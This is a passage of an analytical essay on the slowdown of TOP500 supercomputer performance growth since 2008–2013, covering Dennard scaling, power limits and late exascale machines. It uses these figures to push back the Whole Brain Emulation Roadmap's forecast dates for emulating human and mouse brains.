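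Aggregate performance kept growing at its earlier rate for another five years. It depends heavily on the largest machines, and TOP500 explained in 2014 that very large installations up to June 2013 had offset weak growth lower on the list. Strohmaier said in a 2019 talk that the change at the bottom of the list was "a real clean break", with stable exponential growth before and after it.

The second break was abrupt. In the year to June 2013 the aggregate grew by 81%, from 123 to 223 petaflops. The Register's *Top500* (2013), a news report published with the June 2013 list, projected that the aggregate would reach an exaflops in about two years at that pace. In the following year it grew by 23%, to 274 petaflops. It was at 309 petaflops in November 2014, according to HPCwire (2014), and the June 2018 list is the first in the table above with a total above an exaflops.

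HPCwire's article warned against expecting the standstill to last indefinitely, since several large machines were due from 2015 onwards. Growth did speed up. From November 2014 to June 2018 the aggregate grew by about 46% a year, twice as fast as in the year before, but it never returned to the old rate of more than 80%.

Turnover on the TOP500 list has also slowed. Each TOP500 summary gives the rank that the last system on the new list held, or would have held, on the previous one. A rank near 500 means that few machines have been pushed off the bottom. The rank was 200 in June 2008, 322 in June 2013, 384 in June 2014 and 475 in June 2026. *TOP500 Meanderings* (Feldman, 2017), published on the TOP500's own site, reported that the average time a system spends on the list had tripled since 2008 and was about double the historical average. The Next Platform puts the historical average age of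 a listed system at 7.6 months and the later average at more than 15 months.

These measures don't show why buyers waited longer or bought smaller machines. But a lack of a few very large machines at the top of the list can't explain the slowdown, because the bottom of the list slowed first and most.

### Choosing the first and last machine

A decade time for the top system is calculated from two machines, one at each end of the period, so an unusual machine at either end distorts it. Tianhe-2 was unusual in both its timing and its lead over other machines. insideHPC's *It's Official* (2013) called its appearance a surprise, two years ahead of the expected deployment. *An Analysis of System Balance and Architectural Trends Based on Top500 Supercomputers* (Khan, Sim and colleagues, 2021) studied every Top500 list from 1993 to 2019 and found that the gap between the fastest machine and the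 median one was widest in June 2013, at almost 400 to 1, compared with a little over 100 to 1 in 2019.

A fast machine at the boundary makes growth look quicker before 2013 and slower after it. One test of this effect is to start instead from Titan, the Oak Ridge machine that Scientific Computing World gives as the previous record holder, with 17.59 petaflops in November 2012. The decade time is then 3.6 years before the break and 6.5 years after it. Another test is to assume that Tianhe-2 had arrived on schedule, in June 2015, with the same score. The decade time would then be 3.8 years before the break and 6.1 years after it.

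| Starting machine | Final machine | Years | Growth | Decade time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadrunner, June 2008 | LineShine, June 2026 | 18 | 2,140-fold | 5.4 |
| Titan, November 2012 | LineShine, June 2026 | 13.6 | 125-fold | 6.5 |
| Tianhe-2, June 2013 | Summit, June 2018 | 5 | 3.6-fold | 9.0 |
| Tianhe-2, June 2013 | Frontier, June 2022 | 9 | 32-fold | 6.0 |
| Tianhe-2, June 2013 | El Capitan, November 2024 | 11.4 | 51-fold | 6.7 |
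| Tianhe-2, June 2013 | LineShine, June 2026 | 13 | 65-fold | 7.2 |
| Tianhe-2, June 2013 | LineShine, November 2026 | 13.4 | 65-fold | 7.4 |

The Roadrunner row is lower than the others because it covers five years of fast growth and thirteen of slow growth. Without it, the estimates range from 6 to 9 years, and the three that start in 2013 and end in or after November 2024 range from 6.7 to 7.4. The last two rows compare the same two machines, and the decade time rises by 0.2 years between them only because five months passed without a new leader.

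The series normally rises in jumps like these. Khan and colleagues found that a new No. 1 has on average doubled the score of the one it replaced. Strohmaier's list of past leaders has fifteen new leaders after the CM-5, up to and including Tianhe-2. That is one every 16 months, with an average increase of a factor of 2.4. Since Tianhe-2 there have been six (Sunway TaihuLight, Summit, Fugaku, Frontier, El Capitan and LineShine), or one every 26 months, with an average factor of 2.0. The steps are slightly smaller, but most of the slowdown at the top comes from the longer wait between them. In the most extreme case, Tianhe-2 led six lists in a row, so measuring growth at the top between June 2013 and November 2015 would have shown none.

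Scores can also change without a new machine. Summit measured 122.3 petaflops when it first led the list and 148.6 a year later, and El Capitan went from 1.742 to 1.809 exaflops during 2025.

The start date barely affects the aggregate's growth rate. Measured from November 2012, June 2013, November 2013 or June 2014 to November 2026, the aggregate takes 6.7 to 6.9 years to grow tenfold. That makes it the better measure of the underlying pace, although a forecast based on the world's fastest computer needs the top system's growth rate. The two rates are close enough that seven years is a fair round figure for both. A cautious range for the top system alone is 6 to 7.5 years.

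### Why one line through the whole record hides the break

A single line from the CM-5 in 1993 to LineShine in 2026 would make the break hard to see on a chart. The line would show tenfold growth every 4.4 years. Its worst miss would be in June 2013, when it would be at 2.3 petaflops and Tianhe-2 reached 33.86. That is a factor of fifteen, but it would take up only about 15% of the height of a logarithmic chart spanning 7.6 factors of ten. A line fitted to all the points would miss by less in the middle but run too high at both ends.

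A long run of machines from the middle years sits well above the straight line, which means that the true curve bends. Roadrunner, for example, was already six times faster than the line in 2008. If growth were steady with random jumps, machines would fall above and below the line in no particular order.

The single line also gives bad forecasts, because its slope matches neither period. It puts the next tenfold gain after LineShine in late 2030, while the rate since 2013 puts it in 2033. For a 10,000-fold gain, the difference grows to eleven years.

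A comparison with Moore's law shows the slowdown without any curve fitting. The fastest machines improved faster than Moore's law for twenty years and have improved more slowly than it for the past thirteen. Khan and colleagues doubled the CM-5's score every eighteen months and found that Tianhe-2 reached almost 100 times the projected score and Summit 18 times. The Tianhe-2 figure seems to use the 61.4 petaflops that the machine reached after a later upgrade, because its original score gives 55 times. The projection reaches 250 petaflops in June 2026, and LineShine is only nine times faster than that.

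The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) shows how much the choice of trend line matters. From a TOP500 chart, it estimated that the trend would have put the biggest machine of November 2025 at a peak of perhaps 8 exaflops and the entry level above 10 petaflops. El Capitan's peak was 2.8 exaflops and the actual entry level was 2.57 petaflops, so the shortfalls look like factors of three and four. But if top scores had kept growing from Tianhe-2's at the 1993–2013 rate, they would have reached about 126 exaflops by then. The trend line that gives 8 exaflops must be much flatter than the old trend, so a shortfall measured against it leaves out most of the slowdown.

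### The gap from the Roadmap's own lines

Re-dating the Roadmap requires a comparison with Sandberg and Bostrom's own trend lines. In these, the top system's performance grows tenfold every 3.7 years, starting from Roadrunner, and the 500th system's grows tenfold every 3.92 years, with the units corrected. The table counts both from June 2008.

| List | Top system: projected | Actual | 500th system: projected | Actual |
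|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | 23 petaflops | 33.86 petaflops | 170 teraflops | 96.6 teraflops |
| June 2018 | 517 petaflops | 122.3 petaflops | 3.2 petaflops | 716 teraflops |
| June 2026 | 75 exaflops | 2.198 exaflops | 351 petaflops | 2.66 petaflops |
| November 2026 | 97 exaflops | 2.198 exaflops | 449 petaflops | 2.857 petaflops |

Five years after the Roadmap, the top system, Tianhe-2, was about one and a half times faster than the Roadmap had projected. By June 2018 the top system was four times slower than projected, and by June 2026 it was 34 times slower. The 500th system was already behind its projection in 2013. By June 2026 it was 132 times slower than projected, and by November it was 157 times slower.

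If raw supercomputer performance grows tenfold every 3.9 years, the Roadmap's slower rate, the trend line reaches 42 exaflops in June 2026, 19 times LineShine's score. The factor of 34 is still the right one for the level 4, 5 and 6 dates, because they assume tenfold growth every 3.7 years.

Delays are easier to interpret than ratios. The Roadmap's line, which rises tenfold every 3.7 years, passed LineShine's speed in the autumn of 2020, about five and a half years before LineShine appeared. The formula for the 500th system passed 2.857 petaflops in the spring of 2018, and the actual 500th system took another eight and a half years to reach that speed. Both delays are still growing. If the top system's speed keeps taking 7.2 years to grow tenfold, the factor by which it falls short of the Roadmap's line will increase by about 35% a year, doubling in a little over two years.

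### The two lists of 2026

The recent growth figures would look worse without LineShine, which first appeared on the TOP500 list in June 2026. IT-Online, which reprinted TOP500's announcement, reported that the machine reached two exaflops without graphics chips or other accelerators. It raised the number of exascale machines on the list from four to five.

LineShine also had a large effect on the aggregate, which rose by 25% in six months, from 14.99 to 18.74 exaflops. It supplied 2.2 of the additional 3.75 exaflops, and HPC7, a new machine at the Italian energy company Eni, supplied almost 0.6. Without LineShine the increase would have been about 10%. LineShine has less effect on the long-run trend. Leaving it out of the November 2026 total raises the aggregate's decade time since 2013 from 6.9 years to 7.1. If El Capitan had still led the list in November 2026, the decade time for the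 top system since Tianhe-2 would be 7.8 years.

The November list had 27 new systems, the fewest ever "by a wide margin", according to TOP500. The Next Platform had counted 45 a year earlier and already thought that list weak. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that none of the top ten machines improved its score. The largest new system, South Korea's Hanggang, entered in twelfth place with 342.6 petaflops and accounted for about two fifths of the rise in the list's total performance. The speed at 50th place rose by 12% and at 100th place by 4%.

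At the rate implied by its 4.4% rise between June and November, the aggregate would take more than twenty years to grow tenfold. That interval is too short to extrapolate from, and part of the slowdown may be due to new hardware going to AI data centres that never submit a score. Over the full year to November 2026 the aggregate grew by 31%, somewhat below its average of 40% a year since 2013.

A similar lull occurred in 2020. That November, TOP500 also reported a flattening growth curve and the fewest new entries since the project began, after the aggregate rose by about 9% in five months. Over the next five years the aggregate grew sixfold, a decade time of 6.3 years. The totals published so far therefore give no firm reason to replace the seven-year figure for the top system and the aggregate with a slower one. The 500th system did not recover in this way. It grew by about 14% a year over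 those five years, and by 11% in the year to November 2026.

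## Why growth slowed and exascale machines came late

Revised dates for brain emulation depend on whether the slower growth will last, which depends on its cause. If a recession or tight budgets held buyers back, growth could return to its old pace. If chips stopped improving as they used to, forecasts should use the slower pace of a tenfold increase every seven years. The evidence mostly supports the second explanation, although the problems with chips took several years to affect the top-ranked machines.

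### Dennard scaling

A processor computes by switching transistors on and off. Every switch charges or discharges a transistor and the wire attached to it, which takes energy proportional to C × V². C is the capacitance, a measure of how much charge these parts hold at a given voltage, and V is the supply voltage. A logic gate (a few transistors that together perform one logical step) therefore uses power in proportion to

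C × V² × f

where f is the number of times it switches per second.

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when every dimension of a transistor and every voltage on it shrink by the same factor, k:

- Capacitance falls to C/k, because the wires are shorter.
- Voltage falls to V/k.
- The gate switches k times faster, so f rises to kf.

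The power per gate becomes (C/k) × (V/k)² × kf, which is the old power divided by k². Each gate also takes up 1/k² of its old area, so k² times as many fit on the chip. A square millimetre of chip therefore uses the same power as before, which is known as Dennard scaling. Dennard and his colleagues tested it by building transistors in two sizes, one five times smaller than the other, and the small ones behaved much as predicted.

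According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), the scaling factor k has typically been 1.4 per generation of chips. Each generation therefore had about twice as many gates, each 1.4 times faster, for the same power. This gave about 2.8 times as much computing per watt, so a supercomputer centre could replace an old machine with a much faster one without enlarging its electricity supply.

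Real chips got hotter anyway, because designers raised clock speeds faster than the rule allowed. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues found in their 2005 paper *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that clock speeds had roughly doubled with each generation and that power density had risen thirtyfold. The National Research Council puts the limit for air cooling at about 130 watts per processor. By the mid-2000s the fastest chips were close to that limit, which left no room for the extra heat that a failure of the scaling rule would bring.

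### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when its control voltage passes a threshold. Below the threshold it still leaks a little current, and the leakage rises exponentially as the threshold falls. How steeply it rises depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size. Even in an ideal transistor at room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts multiplies the leakage by ten, and lowering it by 300 millivolts multiplies it by 100,000.

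Dennard and colleagues noticed this exception in 1974. They wrote that cooling the transistor by the same factor k would fix the leakage but upset the rest of the scaling, so designers of room-temperature chips would have to accept the leakage. Thirty years of shrinking then brought the threshold low enough for leakage to matter. Horowitz and colleagues reported that by 2005 it was a significant part of a chip's power budget and the threshold could go no lower. The supply voltage could not fall much further either, because a gate switches slowly when its supply is only just above the threshold.

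From the mid-1990s until the 130-nanometre generation, chips ran at about 10 volts per micrometre of feature size (the size of the smallest parts on the chip), so a 0.5-micrometre chip ran at 5 volts. High-performance processors departed from this rule one generation earlier. By 2014 the rule would have put a 22-nanometre chip at 0.22 volts, but Horowitz (2014) found that chips running at peak performance still seemed to need 0.9 to 1.1 volts. Energy depends on the square of the voltage, so each switch takes about twenty times as much energy at 1 volt as at 0.22. New transistors with a three-dimensional structure leaked less and allowed a one-time cut of 0.1 to 0.2 volts, which saves between a fifth and a third of the energy.

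The table shows one generation of scaling, with k = 1.4, for a chip that follows Dennard's rule and for two chips whose voltage stays constant. Each entry is a multiple of the previous generation's value.

| | Size and voltage shrink | Only size shrinks, clock speeds up | Only size shrinks, clock stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Switches per second | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
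| Power per gate | 0.51 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Gates per square millimetre | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Power per square millimetre | 1 | 1.96 | 1.4 |

When voltage stops falling, a chip whose clock speed keeps rising needs almost twice the power per square millimetre in each generation. At a fixed clock speed it needs 40% more, unless the designers leave part of it idle. Computing per watt improves only 1.4-fold per generation instead of 2.8-fold. A keynote speaker quoted by insideHPC put the actual gain after Dennard scaling ended at about 1.3-fold. Over three generations that gives a 2.2-fold improvement, compared with 22-fold under Dennard scaling.

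Designers stopped raising clock speeds and put more cores (separate processing units) on each chip. Two cores at half speed can do the work of one at full speed for less power, because slower circuits need less energy per operation. But the program has to divide its work between the cores, and The Next Platform notes that doubling the number of cores rarely doubles the speed, whereas doubling the clock speed reliably did. LineShine's processors have 304 cores each and run at 1.55 gigahertz, about half the clock speed of the processors that Izhikevich used for his brain model in 2005.

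### Machines stopped gaining processors

Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, investigated which part of the growth had slowed. They looked at the new systems on each list, excluding those with accelerators (graphics chips and similar add-on processors) or other unusual designs, and measured the performance of each processor and the number of processors per machine.

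| | Performance per processor | Processors per machine | Product | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2008 | 1.45 a year | 1.29 a year | 1.87 | 1.91 a year |
| After 2008 | 1.45 a year | 1.07 a year | 1.55 | 1.55 a year (500th system) |

Performance per processor grew at the same rate throughout, because extra cores made up for the stagnant speed of each core. But growth in the number of processors per machine fell from 29% a year to 7%, which accounts for almost the whole slowdown at the bottom of the list. Over eleven years, this change reduces a thousandfold gain to a hundredfold one.

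Strohmaier gave a different emphasis in his 2019 talk, where he blamed the end of Dennard scaling. The 2015 figures rule out the simplest version of that explanation, in which machines improved more slowly because their processors did. They are compatible with an indirect version, in which each new processor needs more power and cooling for the same gain, so machines with more processors cost more to run and buyers add fewer. This link is an inference, because Strohmaier and his co-authors did not measure power or prices.

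The largest supercomputers are still growing by adding cores. TOP500 reports that the average system had 305,354 cores in June 2026, up from 270,522 six months earlier. LineShine's 13.79 million cores, averaged over the list's 500 systems, account for about four fifths of that rise.

### How the largest machines kept up until 2013

Growth slowed at the bottom of the list five years before it slowed in the aggregate. Strohmaier, as reported by The Next Platform, attributes the gap to differences between buyers. Most systems near the bottom belong to companies, which are sensitive to price. When a new machine offered less improvement than they expected, they put off buying or bought a smaller one. The largest systems belong to government laboratories with fairly stable yearly budgets. The laboratories could save for an extra year or two and then buy a bigger machine, which hid the slowdown.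 By 2013 they could not delay purchases any longer, partly because they also needed newer memory, storage and networks.

Accelerators also helped. Khan and colleagues compared 27 machines that ranked in the top five between 2009 and 2018. Those with accelerators averaged 5.5 gigaflops per watt, and those without averaged 1.1. This fivefold gap overstates the benefit, because most of the machines without accelerators were older. Sequoia, which led the list in June 2012 without accelerators, reached 2.18 gigaflops per watt. Titan, which used accelerators and replaced it that November, reached 2.14. LineShine has no accelerators and is only 15% less efficient than El Capitan, which has them. The number of accelerated systems on the list rose from 19 in 2011 to 139 in November 2018, and Tom's Hardware counts 291 in November 2026. Each buyer can gain performance from switching to accelerators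 only once, so this source of growth is running out too.

The other source was electricity. Feldman reports that the largest power draw on the list rose from about 2 megawatts in 2007 to 17.8 in 2017 (the article misprints megawatts as kilowatts). The table lists some of the machines that led the list. Power figures for the first three are their scores divided by the efficiencies that Khan and colleagues give.

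| Machine | First led the list | Linpack score | Power (megawatts) | Gigaflops per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadrunner | June 2008 | 1.026 petaflops | 2.3 | 0.44 |
| K Computer | June 2011 | 10.51 petaflops | 12.7 | 0.83 |
| Titan | November 2012 | 17.59 petaflops | 8.2 | 2.14 |
| Tianhe-2 | June 2013 | 33.86 petaflops | 17.8 | 1.90 |
| Summit | June 2018 | 143.5 petaflops | 9.8 | 14.67 |
| Frontier | June 2022 | 1.353 exaflops | 24.6 | 55.0 |
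| El Capitan | November 2024 | 1.809 exaflops | 29.7 | 60.9 |
| LineShine | June 2026 | 2.198 exaflops | 42.2 | 52.1 |

(K Computer, Summit, Frontier and El Capitan improved their scores after first taking the lead, and the table gives later results. Tianhe-2's power comes from Lobner, LineShine's efficiency from TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), and the power figures for the last three machines from Tom's Hardware.)

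A machine's speed is the power it draws multiplied by its efficiency, and growth at the top slowed mainly because power grew more slowly. In the five years from Roadrunner to Tianhe-2, speed rose 33-fold, with efficiency up 4.3-fold and power up 7.6-fold. In the thirteen years from Tianhe-2 to LineShine, speed rose 65-fold, with efficiency up 27-fold and power up only 2.4-fold. At these rates, efficiency would take about 8 years to grow tenfold in the first period and 9 in the second, while power would take less than 6 years in the first and about 35 in the second.

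On these figures, slower growth in power use accounts for about nine tenths of the slowdown among the fastest machines. The share falls to a little over half if Titan marks the boundary instead of Tianhe-2, which used a lot of power for its speed. Either way, laboratories had been keeping up with the trend partly by buying much more electricity, and that could not continue at the same pace.

The period of slowest growth fits this account. Between Tianhe-2 and Summit, efficiency rose almost eightfold, faster than before, but Summit drew 45% less power than Tianhe-2. A machine with Summit's efficiency and Tianhe-2's power draw would have reached about 260 petaflops in 2018. Since then, power use has grown more than efficiency. LineShine uses over four times as much power as Summit but is only 3.5 times as efficient.

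According to Feldman, a site that reaches the limit of its data centre's electricity supply has to build a bigger facility, wait for more efficient hardware or send some of its work to the cloud, and all three slow the growth of the list. Electricity costs also matter. If LineShine drew 42.2 megawatts all year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $37 million. In less than three years, the bills would match the roughly $100 million that Sandberg and Bostrom gave as Roadrunner's price.

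### The economic explanation

When the slowdown first appeared, some observers blamed the recession that began in 2007, which cut government and corporate spending. The timing fits the slowdown of the 500th system, and companies own most of the machines at that end of the list. But the list's aggregate performance kept growing at its old pace through the recession and slowed only in 2013, after the recession was over. Growth should also have recovered if the spending cuts were temporary, yet the 500th system's performance has grown more slowly in each period since.

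The aggregate partly recovered after 2014, but owners were also keeping their systems longer. TOP500 found that the top ten in November 2015 was older than it had ever been. Six of the machines dated from 2011 or 2012, and only three from 2015.

Machines were replaced more slowly, but that also needs a cause. Market forecasts suggest that slower growth in spending was not the main one. Feldman reports that Hyperion's analysts expected spending on supercomputer servers to grow by 5.8% a year from 2017, compared with 7.3% in their 2012 forecast. That drop of 1.5 points explains very little of the fall in aggregate performance growth from 84% a year to 40%. These are forecasts, not records of actual spending, but the difference is so wide that even a large error would leave the same conclusion, that buyers were getting less additional performance for their money.

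The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* offered a later economic explanation. It suggested that universities and smaller countries were holding on to their budgets until they saw how well the new exascale designs worked. On the November 2019 list, the top 24 systems were all unchanged and aggregate performance had grown by 6% in six months. If buyers were waiting, growth should have jumped once the exascale machines arrived. It sped up a little between 2020 and 2025 but stayed far below the old rate. The article had predicted that any surge would be brief, because none of the exascale technologies would bring back Dennard scaling.

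Tight budgets and delayed purchases explain some of the ups and downs in growth, including quiet lists like those of 2013, 2019 and perhaps November 2026. They do not explain why average growth stayed low for thirteen years, so a forecast should not assume a return to the old rate.

### Exascale machines, planned for 2018

DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a study of exascale computing in 2008, the year Roadrunner reached a petaflops. Early targets put the first exascale machine at about 2018, in line with the trend. Projecting from Tianhe-2, a later and more favourable starting point, gives the same year. In June 2013 an exaflops was 29.5 times Tianhe-2's score, or 1.47 factors of ten. At the 1993–2013 rate of 3.5 years per factor of ten, reaching it would take 5.1 years, until the second half of 2018.

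In 2013 Horst Simon, then deputy director of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and a TOP500 co-author, argued that exascale would not arrive by 2020. Two years later he told Sieslack, in *A Chat with TOP500 Co-Author Horst Simon*, that he had become convinced in 2012 that supercomputer performance growth was slowing, before the slowdown was visible in aggregate performance. He now expected exascale systems by the middle of the 2020s. He was right about 2020, but Frontier reached exascale in June 2022, slightly earlier than he had expected.

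Power decided the date. Feldman gives the nominal goal for the first exascale machine as 20 to 30 megawatts, which requires between 33 and 50 gigaflops per watt. At the efficiency of each earlier leader, an exaflops would have needed:

- 2,300 megawatts with Roadrunner's technology
- 530 megawatts with Tianhe-2's
- 68 megawatts with Summit's

In principle, a laboratory could therefore have built an exascale machine in 2018 by buying the equivalent of seven Summits and accepting at least twice the planned power. Instead, the builders kept to the power goal and accepted a later date, and Frontier now uses about 18 megawatts per exaflops. The first exascale machine was roughly four years late by the old trend because chips took that long to become efficient enough.

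Individual projects slipped too. The US Department of Energy announced Aurora, a machine for Argonne National Laboratory, on 9 April 2015 as part of a $200 million investment, according to Lobner. The department later had it redesigned for exascale, and the delay let Frontier reach exascale first. Aurora now ranks fourth with 1.012 exaflops and uses 38.7 megawatts. Its efficiency of 26 gigaflops per watt is the lowest of the five exascale machines and less than half that of El Capitan. Frontier was also late, but by less. In August 2020, Khan and colleagues at Oak Ridge still expected it in 2021.

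### The power cost of a level 5 emulation

Level 5 emulation, which simulates the electrical behaviour of neuron compartments, needs 10^22 FLOPS in the Roadmap. El Capitan produces 60.94 gigaflops per watt, so the power is

10^22 ÷ (6.094 × 10^10) = 1.64 × 10^11 watts, or 164 gigawatts

A large nuclear reactor supplies about one gigawatt. The most efficient system on the June 2026 list, a small French machine named KAIROS, delivers 73.28 gigaflops per watt, which would lower the power needed only to 136 gigawatts. Level 4, at 10^18 FLOPS, needs 16 megawatts with El Capitan's technology, and existing sites already supply that much power. Level 6 needs 164,000 gigawatts, far more than the world's power stations produce.

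To run level 5 on 100 megawatts, a little over twice LineShine's supply, a machine has to reach 100,000 gigaflops per watt. That is 1,640 times El Capitan's efficiency, or 3.2 factors of ten. The wait depends on how fast efficiency improves:

| Efficiency measured between | Years per tenfold gain | Years to gain 1,640-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Roadrunner (2008) and El Capitan (2025 score) | 8.1 | 26 |
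| Tianhe-2 (2013) and LineShine (2026) | 9.0 | 29 |
| Summit (2018) and El Capitan (2025 score) | 11.3 | 36 |

The last row may be too pessimistic, because Summit was unusually efficient for its time and ranked second in the world for efficiency in June 2019. A machine with 10^21 FLOPS, a tenth of the level 5 requirement, would need to be only 164 times as efficient as El Capitan was in 2025 to fit in 100 megawatts. At the same three rates, that would take 18 to 25 years, so the machine would arrive between about 2044 and 2051.

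With a decade time of seven years, the top system's speed would rise from LineShine's level to 10^22 FLOPS in 25.6 years. If efficiency grows tenfold every nine years, that machine would draw about 280 megawatts. If efficiency improves only as fast as it did between Summit and El Capitan, it would draw about a gigawatt. Keeping to the seven-year decade time therefore depends on somebody paying for a supercomputer with six to twenty-five times LineShine's power supply. If power budgets stop growing, the top system can improve only as fast as its efficiency, and the decade time rises to between eight and eleven years.

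An emulation that runs slower than real time needs less power. A 100-megawatt machine with El Capitan's efficiency would deliver 6.1 exaflops and could run a level 5 model about 1,640 times slower than real time, or 27 minutes for each second of brain activity. Less precise arithmetic would also reduce the power needed. El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflops on the lower-precision HPL-MxP test, and if it drew the same power there as on Linpack, running level 5 in real time would need about 18 gigawatts instead of 164, which is still far more than any supercomputer's power supply.

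## Recalculating the emulation dates

The fastest supercomputers now take about seven years to become ten times faster, and the causes of the slowdown give little reason to expect a return to 3.7 years. Using the new figure in the Roadmap's forecasts delays its date for level 4 (spiking neurons) by about three years and its date for level 6 (metabolites) by about thirty.

### The formula

The top system on the TOP500 reaches a given requirement at

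date = today + D × log₁₀(requirement ÷ speed of today's top system)

where D is the decade time, the years that performance takes to grow tenfold. The logarithm is the number of factors of ten still to go. The calculations below start from June 2026, when LineShine entered the list at 2.198 exaflops. LineShine still led in November with the same score, so starting from that list would add five months to every date.

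A second formula shows how far a date has moved. The lag already built up is the 5.7 years between the autumn of 2020, when the Roadmap's trend line passed LineShine's speed, and LineShine's arrival. For each further factor of ten, the old line needs 3.7 years and the actual machines need D years. Therefore

delay = lag already built up + (new D − old D) × factors of ten still to go

The lag is recent. Tianhe-2 was about seven months ahead of the line in June 2013, but Summit was 2.3 years behind it in June 2018, Frontier was 2.7 years behind in June 2022, and El Capitan was 4.5 years behind when it took the lead in November 2024. With performance taking 7.2 years to grow tenfold, the lag grows by about six months every year.

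The dates below drop the fraction of a year, as the Roadmap's do.

### Level 4: three years late

The Roadmap's level 4 date needs no projection, because a machine with the required speed already exists. Sandberg and Bostrom expected 10^18 FLOPS in 2019, and Frontier became the first machine on the TOP500 to exceed that speed in June 2022, about three years late. IBM's forecast and the one that Computer Weekly reported from Hans Werner Meuer were off by the same three years, since both also put an exaflops in 2019. Izhikevich's forecast for 2016 implied a smaller requirement of about 3.5 × 10^17 FLOPS, which Fugaku exceeded in 2020, four years after his date.

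These dates are based only on the hardware's arithmetic speed. A speed of 10^18 FLOPS may not be enough to run such a model, since Zanichelli and colleagues find that real-time simulation of a mammalian brain also strains memory and the links between processors, even with simplified neurons.

Level 4 also provides a check on the formula. Counting back from LineShine at 7.2 years per factor of ten puts the first exaflops system in early 2024, but it came in June 2022. The top system improves in jumps, so a date from a smooth curve can be wrong by a year or two even if the growth rate is right.

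The dates are much later for a project that can only use the 500th machine. With its units corrected, the Roadmap's formula puts that machine at level 4 in 2027. The 500th machine of November 2026 ran at 2.857 petaflops, which is 2.54 factors of ten short. At the average rate since 2013, tenfold every 9.1 years, the 500th machine would reach level 4 in 2050. At the slower rate since 2018, tenfold every fourteen years, it would do so in 2062.

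### Levels 5 and 6

Level 5, which adds the electrical behaviour of neuron compartments, needs 10^22 FLOPS. That is 4,550 times LineShine's speed, or 3.66 factors of ten. Three growth rates give three dates:

- 3.66 × 3.7 = 13.5 years, so 2040
- 3.66 × 5.4 = 19.8 years, so 2046
- 3.66 × 7.2 = 26.3 years, so 2052

The first line gives the date if growth returned to its old pace when LineShine was switched on. This date is a lower bound, yet it is seven years later than the Roadmap's 2033. The second line uses the average rate from Roadrunner to LineShine, which mixes fast and slow growth. The third uses the rate since Tianhe-2 and is the best single estimate, because growth has stayed near that pace for thirteen years.

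Level 6 needs 10^25 FLOPS, three more factors of ten. The same three rates give 2051, 2062 and 2074, against 2044 in the Roadmap.

The table also includes both ends of the plausible range for the top system since 2013 (6 and 7.5 years). The last row shows the slowest case from the power calculations, in which sites stop increasing their electricity supply and speed can grow only as fast as efficiency. The mouse column is for a level 5 emulation of a mouse brain.

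| Years per tenfold gain | What it assumes | Mouse, level 5 (10^19 FLOPS) | Human, level 5 (10^22) | Human, level 6 (10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Roadmap's forecast* | *3.7 years, counted from 2008* | *2022* | *2033* | *2044* |
| 3.7 | The old rate returns at once | 2028 | 2040 | 2051 |
| 5.4 | Average of 2008 to 2026 | 2030 | 2046 | 2062 |
| 6.0 | Fast end of the range since 2013 | 2030 | 2048 | 2066 |
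| 7.2 | Tianhe-2 to LineShine | 2031 | 2052 | 2074 |
| 7.5 | Slow end of the range since 2013 | 2031 | 2053 | 2076 |
| 11 | Power supplies stop growing | 2033 | 2066 | 2099 |

If the pace since 2013 continues, the top supercomputer will reach the level 5 requirement between 2048 and 2053 and the level 6 requirement between 2066 and 2076. If power supplies stay fixed, level 5 would be delayed until the 2060s and level 6 until the end of the century.

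The computing requirement is at least as uncertain as the growth rate. If each of the ten state variables in a level 5 compartment needs its own update, the requirement rises to 10^23 FLOPS. At 7.2 years per factor of ten, that moves the date from 2052 to 2060. A tenfold error in the requirement now shifts a date by about seven years, instead of the five Sandberg and Bostrom assumed.

Emulation could be possible earlier if it runs slower than real time. A level 5 model running a hundred times slower than real time needs a hundredth of the computing power, which brings the date forward from 2052 to 2038. Running it a thousand times slower brings the date forward to 2031.

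### Why the delay depends on the level

The next table splits each delay into its two parts, using a new decade time of 7.2 years. It also includes level 9, which tracks how protein complexes are distributed inside the cell.

| Emulation | Factors of ten beyond LineShine | Lag already built up | Added by slower growth | Total delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, level 4 | None | | | About 3 (observed) |
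| Mouse, level 5 | 0.66 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 8 |
| Human, level 5 | 3.66 | 5.7 | 12.8 | 18.5 |
| Human, level 6 | 6.66 | 5.7 | 23.3 | 29 |
| Human, level 9 | 11.66 | 5.7 | 40.8 | 46.5 |

(Subtracting the Roadmap's dates from the new ones gives delays about half a year longer. Its formula counts from the start of 2008, and the lag of 5.7 years counts from June, when Roadrunner first led the list.)

Every emulation still ahead is delayed by the same 5.7 years, plus 3.5 years for each factor of ten in computing power still to go, because a tenfold increase now takes 7.2 years instead of 3.7. An estimate of how long slower supercomputers have delayed brain emulation therefore has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the level of detail. Two people who agree completely about the computers should still give different delays if one thinks spiking neurons are enough (three years) and the other thinks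 the model needs metabolites (about thirty).

Disagreement about the required level of emulation also now makes a bigger difference to the date. The Roadmap's dates for levels 4 and 5 are fourteen years apart. With Frontier as the level 4 machine and 2052 as the level 5 date, the gap is thirty years.

### Mouse and other animal brains

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated dates for emulating smaller brains by assuming that the computing load grows in proportion to the number of synapses, which they thought likely for compartment models. A mouse has 0.1% as many synapses as a human, so a level 5 mouse emulation needs about 10^19 FLOPS. For the mouse, they subtracted 11 years from the human date, which gives 2022.

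No machine has come near the required 10^19 FLOPS on the TOP500's test. That speed is 4.5 times LineShine's, or 0.66 factors of ten, so at 7.2 years per factor of ten the new estimate is 2031. Because that date is only about five years away, even the extreme growth rates in the table above move it by no more than three years.

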